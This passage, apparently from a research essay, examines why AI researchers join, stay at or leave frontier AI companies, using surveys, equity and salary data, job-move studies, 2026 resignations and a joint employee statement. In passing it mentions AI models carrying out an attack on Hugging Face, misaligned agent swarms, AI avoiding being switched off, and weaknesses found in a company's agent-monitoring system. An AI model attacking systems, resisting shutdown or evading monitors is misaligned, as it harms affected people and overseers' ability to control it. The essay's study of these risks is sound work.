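Field thinks unfamiliarity explains part of the scepticism. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would do some of the same things to achieve them, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems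 more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

These correlations can't show that learning about safety makes people worried, because worried people have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of them clearly changed opinions. One short passage is a weak test of education, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining the arguments will change who joins AI companies.

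### Willingness to do military work

The surveys most relevant to job choices are about military work, and the best known are several years old. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for a 2020 report. Only about a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded projects, while the rest were positive or neutral. The main attraction was access to unusual resources and interesting problems, and the main objection was discomfort about how the military would use the work.

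Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019. Most opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. They objected much less to work on military logistics, such as software that plans the movement of supplies.

These results are compatible, because people may object to a particular use of their work more than to the customer. An army could recruit many AI specialists for logistics or maintenance, even if few would agree to build weapons. But both surveys were done before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, either of which could have changed opinions. In the 2024 UCL survey, researchers were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for healthcare and education, though someone with that preference could still accept a defence contract.

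### Recent surveys and company staff

Recent surveys have focused on AI's dangers and the pace of its development. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, 2026) describes a survey of 272 AI experts from industry, academia, government and the community, who rated AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ too much to show whether opinion has shifted since 2024, when four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. Some people who want governments to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development still work on it, including the frontier company employees who signed the statement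 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Company staff don't seem to join simply because they have failed to notice the danger. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The company researchers were less sceptical than the academics that it would lead to explosive growth, yet they still worked at frontier companies.

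In the UCL survey, by contrast, researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Karanam points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same proportion of academics and industry researchers named existential risk as their main worry. But "industry" includes banks, carmakers and small software firms as well as OpenAI. If 2% of the UCL sample worked at frontier AI companies, that would be about 85 people, and 3% of them would be two or three, so the survey provides little evidence about what those companies' employees think.

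### From an answer to a job

The wage model suggests a more basic problem, which is that none of these surveys asked for the lowest salary at which a person would accept the job. That salary is what matters to an employer. Two researchers may both "strongly oppose" a project, though one would join for an extra $20,000 a year and the other would refuse $20 million. Even an accurate count of refusers could mislead, because an employer needs only enough willing people to fill its posts.

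The answers are more useful for predicting which reasons might persuade people. Researchers who fear misuse may accept a job if the company promises strict controls on its customers, while those who fear losing control of the technology would need a different assurance. Researchers' opposition to weapons suggests that telling staff what a project is for could affect who agrees to work on it.

A better survey would ask researchers to choose between two hypothetical jobs that differed only in employer and salary, then raise the salary of the job they rejected until they changed their minds. A survey of Russian weapons scientists after the Cold War came somewhat closer by asking whether they would consider working in particular foreign countries. Researchers could still exaggerate their scruples, since nobody would actually offer them the money. The survey team could contact them again two years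 later and compare their answers with the jobs they had taken.

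## Pay and job moves in the AI labour market

Unlike survey answers, records of pay and job moves show which offers people accepted, but they don't show why and seldom show which offers people refused. The records also vary in quality. Company filings, job adverts, court testimony and government earnings data are documents, while most of the famous nine-figure offers are known from press accounts of private negotiations.

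### Salary, equity and vesting

Frontier AI companies pay their staff in salary and equity, usually stock options or restricted stock units. An option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so an option to buy at $3 is worth $80 when the share sells for $83. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share for free. Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own either kind outright, usually by staying for a set time. On a simple four-year schedule, someone promised 4,000 shares gains 1,000 at the end of each year. If they leave after two years, they keep 2,000 and lose the rest.

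Equity sets AI companies apart from other high-paying employers. Their salaries are high, but plenty of surgeons and lawyers earn as much. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers (a senior grade) $320,000 to $405,000 a year, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) uses the company's final prospectus to estimate the staff's equity at $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The estimate counts 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, all valued at $83.

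Few employees will have received close to that average. The calculation ignores tax. Employees must also pay an average of $2.91 a share to use their options, which reduces the average by about $1 million. None of the restricted stock units, which make up about $16 million of the average, had vested, so an employee who resigned the next day would normally have lost them.

The prospectus doesn't show how the total is divided among staff, but early employees hold far more than recent ones. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates by an outside firm, Hill.com, that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper and that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. If so, the median employee has roughly $10 million at most, less than a quarter of the average. Hill.com estimated that 600 early employees held more than $100 million,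 while Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, quotes a CNBC figure of at least 400.

Staff can't yet sell most of their stock. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. They can sell the rest in stages over the following year. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives a closing price of $88.30 on the second day, down from $97.17 on the first. Somebody with 100,000 shares lost $887,000 on paper that day, which is more than two years' salary for a staff engineer.

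The average is also a poor guide to what Anthropic offers now. The listing price was about 28 times the average option price because many employees received their options when the company was worth much less, whereas a new recruit's shares start at today's value. To repeat that growth from the $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing, Anthropic would have to be worth more than $40 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year.

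### OpenAI's stock and its delayed listing

OpenAI's staff are still waiting to sell their shares on a stock exchange. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also cut its target valuation in a private funding round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it expected. Employees who had counted on the earlier figure now have about 11% less on paper.

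Two OpenAI co-founders testified about their stakes in the company during the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. Greg Brockman, its president, put his at nearly $30 billion, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, put his at $7 billion, according to Mealha's *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*. Co-founders' stakes are weak evidence about ordinary pay.

The evidence is weaker for other staff. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes OpenAI as offering more stock than its competitors and retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Outsiders worked out an average for Anthropic from its final prospectus, but OpenAI will not have a final prospectus until it lists. OpenAI also let new employees' options vest sooner. This makes an offer more attractive to recruits but gives them less reason to stay later, which may be partly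 why OpenAI needed the bonuses.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In July 2025 Meta began hiring for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and approached researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. Its offers included large cash payments and compensation for the equity that recruits would forfeit by leaving their employers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, visited candidates at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup. In their *Nature* essay *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) mention one of the best-known offers, $250 million over four years to the co-founder of a small company.

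All the figures below are press reports or alleged leaks.

| Who received the offer | Reported terms | Named in |
|---|---|---|
| The most sought-after researchers | Up to $300 million over four years | *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* |
| Co-founder of a start-up | $250 million over four years | Sanders and Schneier |
| Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI | $1 million salary, bonuses, and $100 million to $150 million in equity over five years | Mealha |
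| Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple | Hundreds of millions over several years | *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab | A package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion | *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* |

A headline total may include payments that depend on staying for years or on the share price, so some of these offers may be worth much less than they seem. They also went to very few people. Mealha estimates that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. The table contains almost no information about what Meta pays everybody else.

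### A university salary against a company package

Better evidence comes from *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. It links researchers' publications to US Census Bureau earnings data and follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Annual earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while those of the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000 and average academic pay fell. Earnings are adjusted for inflation and given in 2015 dollars.

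The study doesn't give separate earnings for charities or government institutes. Like universities, they can't offer staff shares in a company that may grow a hundredfold, so a top university salary is a reasonable estimate of non-profit pay, though probably a high one.

Suppose a leading researcher can earn $392,000 a year at a university or $1.94 million a year at a company. The company would pay $392,000 of this in cash, which is close to Anthropic's advertised salaries, and the other $1.55 million in shares that vest at the end of each year for four years.

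| Years completed | Total from the university | Total from the company | Unvested shares lost by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.39 million | $1.94 million | $4.64 million |
| 2 | $0.78 million | $3.88 million | $3.10 million |
| 3 | $1.18 million | $5.82 million | $1.55 million |
| 4 | $1.57 million | $7.76 million | None |

The researcher earns $6.2 million more at the company over the four years, before tax. If the shares halve in value on the first day and stay at that price, the company still pays about three times as much as the university. If the shares become worthless, the two jobs pay the same. An employee who develops doubts about the work after two years would give up $3.1 million by leaving, which is nearly eight years of the university salary.

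Most people who move gain far less than this. In the Census study, the earnings of researchers who left universities permanently for industry rose by 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. Many people have turned down a raise that large to stay in a job they liked.

### From university to industry

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Young researchers account for most of the recent increase in moves into industry, and they went largely to firms with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to be in that group, so the study describes moves to big technology companies better than it describes recruitment by the newer frontier companies.

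Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 paper that used a model based on nearly seven million papers. It found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The ratio is so large partly because it combines the effects of career stage and reputation. It also doesn't measure how many people leave. If one in 10,000 of the veterans moves each year, then one in 100 of the highly cited early-career researchers does, and a university would keep most of them for decades. If one in 1,000 veterans moves, a tenth of the early-career group leaves every year.

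After moving to industry, people in the Census study published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. Anyone who wants to use a company's computing power to produce results that help the whole field should ask before signing how much they will be free to publish.

### From one company to another

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, mapped about 60 people in leading roles and the roughly 40 organisations they had worked for or founded. OpenAI had more arrivals and departures than any other organisation. Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI before leaving, and Thinking Machines Lab's founders had spent an average of about three to four years there. Fletcher and Khan conclude that the most important technical people don't stay anywhere for long.

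These tenures exaggerate the turnover because the two groups include people who left OpenAI to found a rival but omit a colleague who has been there for nine years. A better measure would be a retention rate, such as the share of people who joined a company in a given year and still worked there two years later. Fletcher and Khan's map of 60 prominent people can't provide that figure for any company, let alone for its ordinary engineers.

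Fletcher and Khan also found that people with a background in safety tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or for new companies, while more commercially minded people stayed or came back. Anthropic's founders left over OpenAI's approach to safety. Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence. Leike resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had not kept pace with products, and then joined Anthropic. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Fletcher and Khan worry that these moves concentrate safety expertise outside the largest company, where it has little direct effect on OpenAI's models.

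Some moves don't fit the apparent pattern of people sorting by values. John Schulman, who helped develop training from human feedback, went to Anthropic and left within months for Thinking Machines Lab. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety at OpenAI, co-founded Thinking Machines with people who had specialised in making models more useful. With so few people, a handful of careers can create or erase a trend. The pattern may also be partly circular, because it is easy to call someone "safety-minded" because they later joined Anthropic.

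### How much money explains

Pay influences some moves. Apple declined to match Meta's offer to Pang, and he left. Some applicants to Anthropic reportedly spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching. The founder of one coaching company justified the expense by saying that a new job could add $200,000 to a salary.

The timing of the moves from universities to industry suggests that pay was not the only cause. According to the Census study, top industry pay began rising sharply around 2012, when a program called AlexNet greatly improved image recognition. The moves accelerated around 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If pay had been the only cause, the moves would probably have accelerated earlier. But people can be slow to respond to higher pay, and only a few could get the highest salaries.

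Computing power is another likely reason. The study argues that modern AI needs data and hardware that few universities can afford, so a researcher might move even for the same salary. Colleagues attract people too, especially when a whole group moves. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all founders of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI together, about 15 months after the new company began. Fletcher and Khan suggest that OpenAI may have made them better offers, or that they missed its resources. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies that pay most also tend to have the most computers and many of the best-known researchers. A government could separate these motives by giving some university groups much more computing power, without raising salaries, and counting how many of their members still left.

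Refusals are hard to interpret. Tulloch turned down a reported $1.5 billion in bonuses from Meta, then joined Meta a few months later. His refusal shows that an enormous offer doesn't always work immediately, but it doesn't show that he was willing to give up money for a principle. He was a founder of a company that, by Mealha's account, reached a valuation above $5 billion soon after its launch, and he may have expected his shares to be worth more than Meta's offer.

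When Anthropic's founders joined the new company in early 2021, it had no product, and they could not have known what its shares would be worth. Each founder is now worth about $20 billion, but that doesn't show that they left OpenAI to get rich.

Anthropic seems worried about attracting people who join for the wrong reasons. It reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum for employees, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". The question is a good way to start a conversation but a poor test of motive, because candidates who have paid $4,000 for coaching will know which answer the interviewer wants.

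### Rare skill or reluctance?

Some of this pay may be an immorality premium, but rare skill explains the figures at least as well. A company that spends $20 billion on data centres gains about $200 million from a researcher who makes them 1% more productive. It could pay that researcher tens of millions a year and still profit, even if every candidate admired the work. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* also describes salaries as small compared with the cost of hardware. Top pay also began rising with image recognition, years before most people had heard of a frontier AI company.

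Competing job offers could show a premium more reliably than hypothetical offers in a survey. Suppose 50 researchers had offers from both Meta and Anthropic, and most of those who thought Meta was more reckless would join it only for an extra $500,000 a year. That would be good evidence of reluctance, provided the two jobs offered similar computing power and colleagues.

Equity complicates the comparison because its value depends on what the candidate believes. A candidate offered 10,000 shares at $88 would value them at about $2.6 million if they expected the price to triple, but at $440,000 if they expected it to halve. Someone who thinks governments will soon have to restrict frontier AI has a reason to expect the lower price. So even if a company offers everyone the same number of shares, the offer is in effect better for candidates who are confident about the company's future.

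The Anthropic listing will be a useful test of why people stay. On the day trading began, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. Someone with $10 million in shares they can sell no longer needs the salary, so if they are still there in 2028, they probably like the work, believe in it or want even more money. If many resign as soon as their shares vest and they can sell them, money was probably keeping them there. Departures before the end of 2027 will be harder to interpret, because many employees will still be waiting for permission to sell until then.

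## Resignations, open letters and interviews with staff

Records of pay and job moves show where AI researchers went, but only the researchers can say why. Between July and September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a joint statement about the pace of AI research, and four researchers publicly explained why they had left Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### The departures of September 2026

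Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Two days later his post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026), which complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon, who was 27, was leaving the industry. The speaker of New York's city council later asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October about proposed AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

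Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, and he objected to private companies deciding by themselves to build such a technology. The Next Web points out that he did not call the safety work fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation is therefore evidence of what one insider thought of the company's strategy, not of any rule-breaking by the company.

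Coxon also compared his two employers, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, better information about the risks might put some people off joining OpenAI, but it would do little to deter recruits to Anthropic, many of whom already accept the risks are real and see them as a reason to join. But Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, so he knew OpenAI much better.

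Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post became famous. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he announced that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. He also thinks outsiders can't see enough to do anything about it, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible, which would make it easier to demand them of every company.

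Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at around the same time. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that the move surprised some of his friends and family, because he had enjoyed the job and had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. 刘 (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, adds that he had long thought there was a more than 20% chance that people would lose control of AI, and now felt there were "no adults in the room". At METR he planned to study how models acquire unwanted goals during training and whether the companies' remedies are good enough.

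Bilal Chughtai, who also worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation a few days after Coxon. He said researchers still know very little about how to train AI systems so that their goals match people's, and that the systems' abilities are growing faster than this knowledge is. In his next job, he would help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

The four announcements came within a week or so. Coxon's post can't have caused Benton and Engels to leave, because both had already left in August. But Benton, who had meant to explain his departure at some point, wrote sooner because of Coxon.

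Of the four, only Coxon worked on making models more capable. The other three were safety researchers who intended to keep working on the same dangers elsewhere. The departures therefore removed one person from capabilities research and three from the companies' safety work.

### Objecting without leaving

Two senior researchers backed Coxon publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said companies keep building AI because of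 commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a common suspicion that companies exaggerate the power of their products in such warnings to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. But hearing that a company has no plan for its most serious technical problem would hardly reassure investors. Coxon also left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, giving up his stake in the company's success, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in them.

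These people probably mean what they say, but their sincerity doesn't make Hubinger's 10% accurate. It is a personal estimate of the chance of something that has never happened, and The Next Web notes that some serious researchers put that chance at effectively zero.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This seems to contradict the worry that working at a frontier company makes people complacent, but it could be true even if nobody's opinion had changed since joining. The senior staff may be the most worried because they joined earlier, when Anthropic was a small company founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety. More recent recruits had many other reasons to apply, including the pay.

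Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply each made the other more effective. The resignation was news, so it drew attention to Hubinger's view that AI is dangerous, which usually wouldn't be news coming from a safety researcher. Because Hubinger headed a major safety team, his agreement made it much harder for readers to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

Benton writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel caught between leaving their work to less conscientious people and risking taking part in enormous harm. The difficulty of this choice depends on the job. Hubinger can say that his work reduces the danger he describes, and staying gives him access to unreleased models. A pretraining researcher who stays to object spends most of the week advancing what he objects to, so his objections would have to be very effective to offset his work. Coxon therefore had a stronger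 reason to leave than Hubinger did.

Some people try to change the company before they leave. One former employee, who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind*, first campaigned inside Google against some of its government contracts.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The joint statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Its signers warn that automated AI research could make systems more capable faster than people can learn to understand or control them. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the speed of that research.

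The signers don't ask any company to slow down now, say what would justify a slowdown later, or promise to refuse any work themselves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of them and found that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with somebody neutral to check that every company complies.

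SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day. The total passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by September. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared each company's number of signers with its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff according to LinkedIn |
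|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough because they rely on what people write in their own profiles. They miss anyone without a profile and include people who have left but not updated theirs. The error is probably small for Anthropic, since estimates based on its prospectus give it about 5,300 employees in November. The Google figure of 10,219 is less reliable, because it is far too low for the whole of Google and some of the 199 signers may work outside DeepMind.

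The headcounts also include salespeople, recruiters and accountants. If researchers are more likely than other staff to sign, a company with a higher proportion of researchers will have a higher share of signers, even if its researchers are no more worried than those at other companies. A better measure would be the share of each company's researchers who signed, but outsiders don't know how many researchers each company employs.

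The large gap between Anthropic and OpenAI fits Coxon's description of the two workforces. It may also reflect how easy it was to sign. Both companies endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Nobody at either company had to defy their employer to sign, so signing is much weaker evidence of conviction than giving up a job.

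The signers also disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI said people must coordinate to slow a "deadly race" if they are to survive. A colleague who also signed opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. The blogger thezvi replied that blunter wording would have attracted fewer signers and fewer senior ones, which seems right. But because the wording is mild, a signature doesn't show how worried the signer is.

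The statement shows that at least a thousand people are helping to build something they think the world may need to slow down. One of them, OpenAI's Geoff Penington, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote, "Right now I kind of wish it was harder".

### What researchers say off the record

In public statements, people are bound to favour motives that sound respectable. The journalist Jasmine Sun tried to avoid this by interviewing researchers at frontier companies off the record. She spoke with friends, acquaintances and strangers for about an hour each, asking for their broad views about AI and its effects. She described her findings to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026.

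She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many workers within a few years.

Sun identifies several motives for building the technology anyway. Some researchers are optimistic about what it will do for humanity. Others, whom she calls techno-determinists, think advanced AI is coming whatever they do. Some people also fear that automation will create a "permanent underclass" and want to secure their own future before it does.

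Pessimism about AI can be a reason to join an AI company for people who fear ending up in an underclass. Someone who expects AI to make most labour worthless has a good reason to own part of an AI company, because its shares should be worth most when a salary is hardest to earn. Warning them about mass unemployment would make the job more attractive. Techno-determinism leads to another reason for joining, the familiar argument that someone else would do the job anyway.

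Sun also met a few prominent people who didn't mind humans losing control, or who preferred it. One complained that everyone at a conference was worried about humans after AGI, when the worse outcome would be that "the monkeys are still running the show". She doesn't think this view is common at the companies. Her examples came from a conference and a walk with an acquaintance, and she doesn't say whether either person worked at a frontier company.

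Status also matters, according to Sun. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult for people who want to slow AI down, and she thinks it discourages impressionable young people from choosing safety over capabilities work. She adds that technical safety research is less affected, partly because famous AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI. If so, the insult may mainly discourage people from working on policy and regulation.

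Sun's interviews are more candid because they are anonymous, but nobody else can check them by reading the transcripts or counting how many people gave each motive. Some of the interviewees were her friends, who may resemble her more than they resemble their colleagues. Her list is useful for learning which motives exist, including one that few people would admit to on the record, but not which is most common.

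### People who leave no record

The people in these accounts are not typical employees. By Trask's count, about 96% of staff at the three companies had not signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first evening. Some presumably disagreed with it, others hadn't seen it or were too busy, and a few may have thought it too weak, but the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

People who leave usually have less dramatic reasons and go to a competitor. According to Zeki figures reported by Fortune (2026), 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in such roles for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. The companies were growing quickly, though anyone who read only the resignation posts of September would think that worried researchers were deserting the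 industry.

People who turn down an offer are even harder to observe. They could say the most about why people don't join, but they have no resignation to announce, and companies have no reason to publish their names. Engels's refusal of Anthropic and OpenAI is known only because he mentioned it while explaining a different decision. Frontier companies could ask everyone who declines an offer for their main reason and let an outside researcher publish the totals.

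Even a sincere person may give the wrong reason. Someone who is tired of a job, or has quarrelled with a manager, may believe they left because of the danger of AI. Someone who stays for the money can easily come to believe that a careless replacement would be worse. What people do next partly tests the reasons they give. Engels and Benton said that the companies needed outside scrutiny, then went to work for METR, a non-profit that provides it. Engels turned down two frontier companies to do so. Their conduct fits their explanations well, though METR also offers interesting work and friendly colleagues.

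The motives of those who stay are harder to test in this way, because staying is consistent with nearly every motive. A researcher may stay because they believe in the mission or because they are waiting for shares to vest.

### Whether departures make a company less cautious

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. If the most worried employees resigned in response, the remaining staff would be less worried on average. But at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, recruitment can easily matter more than resignations.

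Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them deeply worried about AI, and ten of the worried ones resign. The worried share falls from 20% to 19.2%. The company then hires 220 people, which is Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires for each departure. If 10% of the recruits are deeply worried, the share falls to 17.5%, but it would have fallen to 18.2% even if nobody had resigned. If 30% are deeply worried, the share rises to 21.2%.

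Resignations matter more at a company that hires only two people for each one who leaves, as DeepMind recently did. If ten people leave and 20 join, and a tenth of the recruits are worried, the share of worried staff falls to 19.0%, compared with 19.8% if nobody had left. The effect may be much larger within a single team. A safety group of 20 that loses two experienced members has lost a tenth of its staff, and perhaps the two people most willing to argue with managers.

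Resignations can still make a company more cautious if they increase outside pressure on it. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew further when company heads themselves called for a slowdown. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who said that Congress should "act with urgency". A researcher who leaves quietly creates no such pressure, and the company loses only that person's work.

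### What the companies did next

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. 刘 reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both publicly agreed with him.

Coxon may not deserve the credit for this, because Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Anthropic and OpenAI had also started to respond before anyone resigned, pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026). Coxon's post may still have led Amodei to publish the essay sooner or make it bolder, though a chief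 executive is unlikely to admit to either.

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced more concrete steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. If its nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

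These steps address some of Coxon's complaint and much of Benton's. Coxon objected to the race itself, and Anthropic is still in it. Benton wanted outsiders to be able to see what the companies are doing, and by November evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk report in October and November. A METR employee and a researcher from Redwood also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. This is some evidence that a safety researcher who leaves a frontier company can still affect what happens there.

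Recruits may also influence the companies they turn down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He claims that, almost every time, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This is a chief executive's recollection and it flatters his company, but it is plausible, because companies that pay so much for researchers have good reason to find out why they lost one. Candidates who turn Anthropic down could likewise tell it which practice put them off.

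## How members of the public are drawn in

People outside AI companies also contribute to AI projects. Some label data for pay, others lend computing power, and criminal syndicates trick or force people into working on frauds that use AI. Many of these contributors have fewer choices than a researcher who turns down Anthropic, who can usually find another well-paid job.

### Kenyan workers and ChatGPT's filter

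In November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Many of them described child sexual abuse, torture or murder in graphic detail. Sama's workers labelled the passages, and OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for such material, which it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reported on the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

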